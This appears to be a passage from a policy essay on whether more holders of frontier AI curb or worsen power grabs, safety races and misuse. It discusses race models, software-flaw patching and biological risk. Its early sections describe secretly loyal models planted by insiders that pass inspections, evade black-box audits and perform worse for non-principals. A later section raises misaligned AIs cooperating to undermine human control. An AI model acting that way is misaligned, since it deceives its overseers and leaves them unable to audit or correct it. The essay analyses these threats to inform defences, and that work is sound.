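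*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a company executive or a foreign state. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which distinguishes it from an accidental flaw from training. A narrow loyalty might be a single fixed action that follows a particular trigger, while a model with a broad loyalty decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

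The coup report describes how such a loyalty could spread. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation trains its successors to be loyal too, and a later generation helps design the software for military robots. By the time the army inspects the robots, the loyalty is several generations old and the systems have worked hard to pass the inspection. A secretly loyal model could also give its principal exclusive access to its full capabilities by performing less well for everyone else.

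*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained simple secretly loyal models of three sizes, then tried to expose them with black-box audits, which test a model without examining its inner workings. The auditors had five levels of access and information. They did better when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but they still caught few of the loyalties. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably picked out the poisoned examples.

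This is only partly encouraging for a rival company or a regulator. The audits failed when the auditors had the kind of access outsiders usually have, and a developer with something to hide would be reluctant to hand over its training data.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a real model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weak evidence of any plot. Someone discovered the behavior, but that is weak evidence that people would discover a loyalty that a model's makers had tried to conceal.

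The opportunities already exist because frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and increasingly help to develop their own successors, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes. The danger also comes from people other than a company's leaders. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives states its highest rating for technical skill among those who might tamper with a model, and lists recruiting insiders among their methods. A company could therefore be selling a model that serves a foreign government even if its executives are entirely honest.

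### What another holder can do

Another holder can narrow the plotters' lead. In one of the coup report's scenarios, a government brings all AI development under its control and a few senior officials, including the president, keep the best hacking capabilities for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. His plan depends on software flaws that nobody else has been able to find. If the army's own engineers had been using the same model for six months, they could have fixed many of those flaws. They would have needed to roughly match the president at finding flaws, but not at persuasion or legal strategy.

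Another holder may also detect hidden loyalties or abuse. The coup report describes a scenario with a single American government project, Prometheus, whose director has his AI researchers make every later system loyal to him. The inspectors find nothing because the project is so far ahead that no other organisation understands its methods. Forethought thinks that if several projects were about equally capable, they could deploy systems that monitor one another. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* supports this idea by arguing that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies, so a model that secretly serves one company's chief executive has no reason to protect another's. Auditors also have a fairly short list of plausible principals to check, and need to catch a loyalty only once for each of them.

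Abuse can be easier to find than a hidden loyalty, because it may leave a trail. If an official asks a model to list the weaknesses of the army's command network, a second organisation that reads the logs may wonder why. Forethought recommends that when a capability is too dangerous to share, several trusted parties should at least be able to see how its holders use it.

Finally, other holders can resist. If two rival companies' models each controlled half of an army's drones, a chief executive who secretly subverted one half would still have to defeat the other. Holders can also resist without violence. If the plotters switched off every system they hosted, another company could keep serving the courts, newspapers and opposition parties. A customer whose only access ran through the plotters' servers couldn't do this, because it would be cut off too.

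The possibility of resistance may also discourage people from attempting a power grab. Forethought suspects that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they happened to find power easy to seize. If so, other holders could prevent coups without having to fight them.

### Another holder is another possible usurper

A company that could stop its rival's coup might be able to stage its own. Suppose each of $n$ holders has a small chance $a$ of attempting a power grab in some period, and each of the others has an independent chance $r$ of stopping it. The expected number of successful power grabs is

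$$n\,a\,(1-r)^{n-1}.$$

When $a$ is small, this is nearly the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula leaves out voters, soldiers and everyone else without a frontier model, so it implies that a lone holder that tries always succeeds. Therefore, only the comparisons between different numbers of holders are informative.

A second holder doubles the number of possible usurpers, so it reduces the risk only if $r$ is above 50%. In general, adding a holder to $n$ existing ones reduces the risk only if $r$ is greater than $1/(n+1)$. The table assumes that $a$ is 1%. Its last column adds a 20% chance that a single cause, such as a government order, disables all the other holders at once.

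| Number of holders | Each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping an attempt | Each has a 20% chance | Each has a 50% chance, but there is a 20% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 1.60% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 1.92% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 2.05% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.34% | 2.02% |

If other holders are strong and independent, ten of them make a successful power grab very unlikely. If they are weak, the risk is highest with four or five holders and falls below the risk with one holder only when there are thirteen. With the shared cause, no larger number of holders makes the risk lower than it is with one. Once there are enough holders to stop nearly every attempt they are free to oppose, each extra holder mainly adds another possible usurper.

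These figures are probably too pessimistic about the second holder because they ignore deterrence. If the chance of an attempt falls in proportion to its chance of success, a second holder reduces the risk as long as $r$ is above about 29%. The figures also treat all holders as equally likely to seize power, which is a worse mistake. Suppose the second holder is an auditor with only a 0.1% chance of attempting a power grab and a 20% chance of stopping one. Even if the company could never stop the auditor, the total risk would fall from 1% to 0.9%. A second company with the same 20% chance of stopping an attempt would raise the total risk from 1% to 1.6%.

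The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar problem in the protection of nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce.

An added guard may be the attacker's accomplice. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Guards may also pay less attention when they think somebody else is watching, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Extra protection can also create new things to protect. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) applied Sagan's idea to Pakistan, where further security measures might have produced a sort of second arsenal outside the normal nuclear depots.

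Holders of frontier AI could fail in much the same ways. If a government stores a copy of a model's weights with a second custodian, so that no single company controls them, a thief can steal them from either place. Company B may assume that the government's auditors are watching company A, while the auditors assume that B would have noticed a problem. A legislature might also allow a president to use a more dangerous model because three companies are supposed to be checking on him. A second holder can still be useful, but these failures suggest that one with a definite duty to inspect particular records is more useful than one that merely has a similar model and might notice something.

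### Holders that only look independent

In the table, the shared cause does more damage than anything else, so it matters how easily holders could fail together. They might do so by agreement. For example, the leaders of two companies could decide to divide power instead of competing for it. Suppose a plotter has a 30% chance of winning over any given holder. If there is only one other holder, the plotter has a 30% chance of success. If there are four and they decide independently, the chance of winning over all four is less than 1%, and each approach risks exposing the plan. But if all four follow the same person's lead, the chance is 30% again.

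That person might well be a head of government. Rival companies in one country can all obey the same government order. Anthropic obeyed such an order in June 2026, when it disabled two of its models for every customer. The government's power over companies protects against a coup by a company, but it also weakens the companies as a check on the government. A commenter on an essay by Ajeya Cotra, discussed below, thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. In that case, the executive branch would have a great deal of control over what the models are trained to do.

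Company leaders and governments can also reach agreements without any order. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, and that President Trump signed it too. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen sees this as a victory for the companies, so it isn't evidence that the president controls them. But it does show rival companies and the president agreeing on terms that give outsiders almost no way to check on the companies.

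Holders may also depend on the same model. Forethought recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could stage a coup by subverting its own products. It adds that this isn't enough if all the suppliers use one AI project's systems to design the robots, because that project could subvert all of them. Five manufacturers would then count as one independent holder. Even if the project intended no harm, a few flaws could let a hacker into most of an army if its systems rushed the designs and reused the same software across most of them.

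Users can also recreate this dependence by choosing the best product. In another of Forethought's scenarios, several companies offer AI advice to an army, and most officers use the best one. A group of senior officers hacks that system and uses it to tell everybody that a coup has wide support and has already succeeded. The competing advisers are still available, but too few people are using them.

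Using models from different developers would have helped there, but it is a fairly good check on a dishonest chief executive and a poorer one on AI that nobody controls. Secret loyalties differ between companies because different people plant them. Faults from ordinary training may differ less. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, which could give many of those systems reasons to undermine human control. If American and Chinese military AI were both badly misaligned, Cotra argues, the two might cooperate against both governments even though their goals were different.

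Even the claim about secret loyalties has exceptions. A foreign intelligence service could recruit insiders at three companies and plant the same loyalty in all their models. A company that used a rival's model to write its training code might also import that model's loyalty.

### Equal access and unequal power

Two groups with the same model can do very different amounts of work if one has more computing power. Suppose a ministry has enough chips to run a million copies and a parliamentary committee has enough for ten thousand. If the work divides evenly among the copies, the committee needs 100 days to do what the ministry does in a day. Forethought warns that the danger of exclusive access remains when people share a model but a few of them control most of the computing power.

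According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Most other holders would presumably have to rent from them or from somebody else who could cut them off. The same work gives an example of inequality that more chips would not remove. A government can combine AI with its security services to repress citizens, while a newspaper with an identical model has no police force.

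Unequal computing power weakens resistance more than it weakens detection. A small group can't win a drone war against an opponent with a hundred times its resources, but it might still find a backdoor if it knows roughly where to look. Once somebody has found the backdoor, engineers can fix it on every machine.

A rapid acceleration in AI progress would be harder to deal with. Cotra observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another on the relevant measures for a couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could become a huge difference in capability, even if neither the leader nor the follower slows down or makes a mistake. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If the useful output of each company's AI workforce doubles every year, the leader produces about 19% more. If output doubles every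 month, the leader produces eight times as much, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 90 times as much.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case of this possibility. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can. If AGI quickly led to much more powerful systems, the first project to build it might be able to disarm every other military power and prevent anyone else from catching up. That project would then be a world government in practice, however many other holders there had been at the start, and it would share power only if it chose to.

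The outcome would depend on how fast progress became, how long the acceleration lasted, and how much the leading project needed outsiders such as chip manufacturers. Forethought published this argument as unfinished work, says it holds the conclusions weakly, and accepts that bottlenecks might slow progress enough for competitors to catch up soon. But if there is a reasonable chance of such an acceleration, the number of holders today is a poor guide to how many could resist a power grab two years later. Other holders would have to act while the gap was still small, and they could do that only if they knew about the leader's internal-only models.

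Keeping several companies level would avoid the problem, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time to make its systems safe.

People could also lose their influence without anybody organising a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces those contributions, institutions have less reason to serve the public. On this account, more holders might not help and could make things worse. Companies and states that keep people in charge would lose ground to competitors that don't, so competition among many holders would push all of them to give people less control.

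### Companies, courts and other states

How much another company helps depends on who is most likely to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that chance comes from routes involving heads of government. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%.

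These numbers assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would add only about 11.5 percentage points to the total chance of this outcome. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The split between heads of government and company leaders is more useful than the totals because it rests on a reason others can examine. A company has to get past its own government, which can see that it is becoming too powerful and stop it.

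Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the same reason for thinking a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world. Cotra is more worried about companies. She thinks that if progress were fast, a company that kept its best systems to itself could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the American military. The disagreement is largely about whether a government would notice in time. A government that can't tell what a company's internal-only models can do would have trouble knowing when to step in, and 8% may then be too low.

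Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that extra companies would be a modest safeguard. If more competition halved the 8% risk from company leaders and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 23% to 19%. Halving the other 15 points instead would lower it to 15.5%. This assumes that the 8% excludes partnerships between a head of government and a company. That seems likely, because a company in such a partnership wouldn't need to get past its government.

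More companies could even make that partnership easier to form. If each company has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to help a head of government seize power, at least one of five will agree about 41% of the time. The others could oppose the plan, but he may be able to seize their computers or have their executives arrested. They make the power grab harder only if they can keep operating after he tells them to stop.

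Courts and legislatures have no drones and little computing power, but they can declare an order illegal, which matters a great deal if soldiers or AI systems will obey only legal orders. They are also unlikely to seize power themselves. Forethought notes that if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of a president and a parliament, the army would be unlikely to support it. In the earlier formula, a court's $a$ is very low, so a court is worth adding even if it has only a small chance of stopping an attempt.

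That advantage depends on people being free to disobey the court. Forethought warns against training widely used AI systems to defer completely to any committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

A court or legislature also needs AI of its own to follow what is happening. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar supported giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A head of government would find it harder to win over a legislative committee that included every major party than one controlled by his allies. Sharing access this way would do little against an autocracy that overtakes the democracies, because the autocracy has no independent courts or opposition parties to receive it.

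Other states can resist a power grab in ways that a country's own institutions can't, because they have armies and a foreign president can't dismiss their officials. *AGI and World Government* suggests that they could demand the weights of the leading country's model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make advanced chips. Such threats could preserve a balance of power, but they could also lead to war. Countries that feared permanent domination might steal weights, skimp on safety or attack the leading project.

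Several governments could instead run a project together. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within, which Forethought thinks would considerably reduce the risk of autocracy. But if the coalition included the whole chip supply chain, outsiders would have much less to threaten it with. Its members would therefore have to check one another, and if five governments always followed the strongest, they would count as only one independent holder.

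## Does another holder make rivals race, or help defenders keep up?

In the calculations so far, each holder has a fixed chance of causing harm, whatever the others do. In practice, a newcomer changes how the others behave. A company that learns of a new competitor may cut its safety testing from three months to one, in which case the newcomer has added risk without doing anything dangerous itself. A newcomer can also reduce the damage others could do. If the firm that writes a hospital's software gets a model, it can use the model to find and fix flaws, which makes the hospital harder to attack even for people who have the same model.

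### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

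A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who wins, while one with $e=1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Whether skipping precautions helps a team win depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 10, teams usually differ so much in ability that skipping precautions, which gains at most one point, rarely changes the winner. If $\mu$ is below 1, a careless team can often overtake a much more capable one.

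Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team can know its budget and staff without knowing what it takes to build such an AI. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster if the team wins, which happens $1/n$ of the time. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

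$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{chance of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win. With five teams, each expects to lose four times out of five, so its carelessness will usually have no effect on the chance of disaster. But a given cut in safety improves its chance of winning as much as it would with two teams.

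Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with maximum enmity, $e=1$.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams, $\mu=2$ | Five teams, $\mu=2$ | Two teams, $\mu=10$ | Five teams, $\mu=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
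| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When every team's capability is public knowledge, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it leads the second team by 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Having more teams makes a close second more likely, which raises the risk.

Five teams are safer than two only when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high (above about 7.3 in this example). In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

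Reducing enmity can do as much good as reducing the number of teams. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the danger depends only on the number of teams, $n$, multiplied by their enmity, $e$, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Mergers can therefore reduce the danger, and so can shared discoveries or joint projects that build trust.

The race model is about developers, so a fifth company that trains its own AI systems adds a racer. Fifty customers that use an AI system on a developer's servers aren't trying to build their own, so they add to the race only through the money they pay.

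### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. That would be a problem for the argument that rival companies can prevent a power grab, because rivals can oppose a leader only if they know roughly what its internal models can do.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that the danger of information depends on how much luck affects the race. In their model, two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much the score matters. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10.

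States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find a wide gap, or drastically cut precautions if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes the race safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. They also give an example of a race that better information might have prevented. Einstein, who had warned Roosevelt about the bomb, later said he would have done nothing to support building it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

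For frontier AI, this suggests that companies should disclose their capabilities early. As long as a lead of a few months decides little, disclosure probably calms the race. But if AI research accelerated so much that a few months became decisive, disclosure could push a company close behind the leader to take desperate risks. The model has only two states, so it doesn't show what a third would change.

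### How much risk does another competitor add?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing through the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at everything. Each company keeps the benefit of arriving sooner, but with $N$ companies it counts only one $N$th of the danger its speed adds. It can also take the commercial prize from $N-1$ rivals. Both incentives to speed up grow with the number of companies. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

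The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison means much. It suggests that the third company adds far more risk than the fifth. With four companies, each already uses all its computing power to make models more capable, apart from a fixed 5% for safety, so the race can't get any faster.

These figures also assume that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but in Gan's calculations total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five.

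Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and when there are more firms, they spend more of the pool on speed and less on safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer from a rival's disaster.

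In this model, the risk depends on more than the number of competitors. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more careful. Such a newcomer would reduce the risk. When there are few firms, giving them more computing power can also make them safer, because they then have enough for both speed and precautions.

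The two models differ on whether a company can slow the race by itself. UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors match only part of the slowdown, and their response to a small one depends on how valuable the prize is. A speed rule that binds every company works much better, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A rule that raised every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower it only to about 54%, partly because the companies would race faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the audits that AI executives agreed to at the White House in September 2026 to do little about the race.

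Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But publication would also make misuse more likely, because it would give those findings to everyone else, including foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm with rivals may delay deployment to learn from their experiments. They find that firms are more likely to rush to deploy when their technologies are more alike.

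It also isn't clear how a newcomer that starts behind would behave. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that lags behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it isn't very capable or its rivals are only moderately hostile. People may be less patient. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race, and found that their position and their rivals' earlier choices influenced how often they chose unsafe development. After accounting for these factors, players' measured appetite for risk didn't significantly predict how often they did so. The result comes from exploratory analyses of a game, so it is only weak evidence of how a company's board would behave. If it carries over, the most dangerous newcomer is a company far enough behind to feel it must cut corners but still close enough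 to keep trying.

### One project or several?

If racing is the problem, an obvious remedy is to merge the competitors. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should do this. They define centralisation as only one project carrying out the initial, large-scale training of AGI models, so several companies under strict regulation would not count.

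A single project would remove competition between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than the race models imply. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety. Companies may examine a rival's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

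The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power in one project could lengthen the American lead, which would allow the United States to slow down later, when the systems became dangerous. But China might centralise too, or try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing it would be politically harder.

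Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke attacks before its defences were ready. If it had enough staff and buildings, it could have more points of entry than several small projects. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive.

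Their greatest concern is power. A single project would have no Western rival able to expose its abuses and no commercial need to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would probably also be closer to the government, because a president has limited attention to divide among projects. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But those checks would be policies, which a very powerful project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

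Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power. Hadshar and Davidson stress that they could easily be wrong, because regulation might fail to restrain several companies, or good security might be possible for one project but not for many. They put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many people's estimates, and accept that a higher figure could change their conclusion. They think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is run.

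A commenter objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Another commenter gave an example in which thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects and a 33% chance at each, the thieves get at least one model about 70% of the time. To match the single project, each of the three would have to keep its risk of theft below about 21%.

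The authors replied to the first commenter that even a short-lived imbalance of power between people with and without advanced AI could make totalitarianism more likely. They didn't address security in the reply, but they had originally argued that the government could provide or require strong protection for several companies, while admitting that they aren't security experts. The commenter's objection about security seems right if the projects have equally good models, since a thief needs to steal only one. If one project is well ahead, its security matters most and lapses at the others matter less, but the others are also less able to stop it from seizing power.

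The second commenter argued more broadly that each project is another chance to build a catastrophically misaligned AI, so there should be as few as possible. One of the authors answered that a single good project might save the rest, for instance by working out how to align AI and sharing the method. On this view, five projects, two of which have solved alignment, are better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable work. The author expected the advantage of a good project to hold for the next few years, but accepted that it could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. They therefore disagreed partly about whether people with good systems can protect everyone from people with bad ones.

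### When attackers and defenders both improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. One of their examples is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$. If the two search independently, the attacker ends up with an average of

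$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, there are none left. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later.

The same can happen on a battlefield. A wall along half a border protects very little, because the enemy goes round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern when a fully defended point is safe from attack, a defender who invests enough can cover every point, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship's defenders can't fill the whole sky with interceptors.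 If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through.

It matters a great deal who gets a model that finds software flaws. Suppose the model raises the number of flaws its user finds from 10 to 90.

| | Defender without the model | Defender with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker without the model** | 9 usable flaws | 1 |
| **Attacker with the model** | 81 | 9 |

Giving the model to the defender is worth eight flaws if the attacker never gets it and 72 if the attacker does. This is a good argument for defenders' early access when other developers are months away from a similar model, as Anthropic believed in 2026. Each additional defender could still lose or misuse the model, but attackers would eventually have something like it anyway.

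The calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is doubtful when programmers are using AI to write more software than ever. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries overlap no more than they would by chance. If similar tools find similar flaws, the defender does better. The most important assumption is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it finds 90 flaws and repairs only nine, an attacker with the model has about 82 left to use, the same number as if the defender had never had the model.

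### Did early access lead to faster patching?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, provides some evidence that early access helps defenders. Anthropic reported that after a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches in its latest release.

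Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which has public code and often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches within its usual 90-day disclosure period, and thought its count had missed some patches that nobody announced.

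The security expert Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He also found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

A later count didn't look much better. Nearly five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's 26,153 findings with its public ledger of disclosures. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, both below 2% of the total. About nine in ten findings had not yet reached the maintainers, because people had to check them first.

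That percentage makes the repair work look worse than it was, since maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported, and many of the findings may be minor or mistaken. Among the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. But it makes no difference to users whether a flaw is waiting to be checked or fixed. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that somebody had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Others were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers might too.

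Speed matters because attackers often exploit flaws before they become public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that, among flaws in the Glasswing firms' products with evidence of exploitation, attackers had already used more than half by the time the flaws became public. A quick patch after publication comes too late for these flaws, so the defender has to find them before the attacker does. Publication also helps attackers, since those without Mythos Preview can still study every flaw that the firms publish.

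Early access clearly helped defenders find more flaws, and it probably sped up repairs at companies that own their code and employ people to fix it. None of the counts from Anthropic or its critics compares Glasswing firms with similar firms that lacked the model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from access. Anthropic reports that business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code. A fifty-first organisation is therefore worth admitting if it can repair important software, but one that only adds to the flaws waiting for volunteers to fix would bring the usual risk of a leak and little protection.

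### When one misuse is enough

Software defenders can fail many times and still limit the damage, because leaving attackers nine usable flaws is much better than leaving them 81. Partial defense is not enough if a single successful attack could kill a large part of humanity.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He regards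 the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He illustrates it with two weapons, either of which a semi-skilled team of five could make in a year. If the weapon is a small, bulky nuclear bomb, terrorism becomes much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that could kill billions after release at a single point, one successful group is enough, so civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

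Such a group would need unusual motives. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too, and argues that any large enough population includes some. If one in 10,000 people able to destroy civilisation would do it, there is a 63% chance that a group of 10,000 of them includes at least one who would. Vetting could greatly reduce that chance for a short list of laboratories, but could hardly do so for the general public.

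Pathogens also fit the conditions for successful defence poorly. Garfinkel and Dafoe left them for future work, but the differences from software are fairly clear. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, and the patch usually closes the hole completely. A vaccine must be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, and it may protect them only partly. The first Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, yet the first approval in a Western country came nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. In that time, a contagious disease can spread from one undefended place to many others.

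More holders could still help with biological defence. Researchers might use AI to design vaccines sooner or detect outbreaks earlier, and better indoor ventilation would work against many pathogens even if nobody knew which one to expect. But most of these protections have to be in place before an attack, and even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still need to be vaccinated. Until the protections exist, they offset little of the risk that each extra holder of a dangerous biological capability adds, whereas an extra holder of a capability for finding software flaws may remove more risk than it adds. One model can have both capabilities, so a developer may want to let many organisations use it for software security but very few use it for work on pathogens.

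Keeping the number of holders small doesn't protect against every black ball. Bostrom also imagines a world in which nuclear powers could destroy each other's weapons in a surprise attack. Two governments would then be enough for a catastrophe, because each would have a reason to strike first.

Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing and global governance. He thinks full protection against technologies that let individuals kill millions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. That surveillance would also make it much easier for a government to crush opposition, so it could make a power grab more likely. Bostrom suggests a narrower measure for biology. Governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Biologists would still get the DNA they needed,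 much as customers can use a hosted model without having its weights.

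## What happened when smallpox stocks and nuclear weapons were limited to a few holders?

In 1975, at least 75 laboratories kept samples of the smallpox virus. Since 1984, only two have had permission to. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has grown from one in 1945 to nine today, but governments worked hard to slow the spread, and the total is far lower than many people once expected. The smallpox case is mostly about accidents and leaks, while the argument over nuclear weapons is largely about whether holders restrain one another.

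### From 75 laboratories to two

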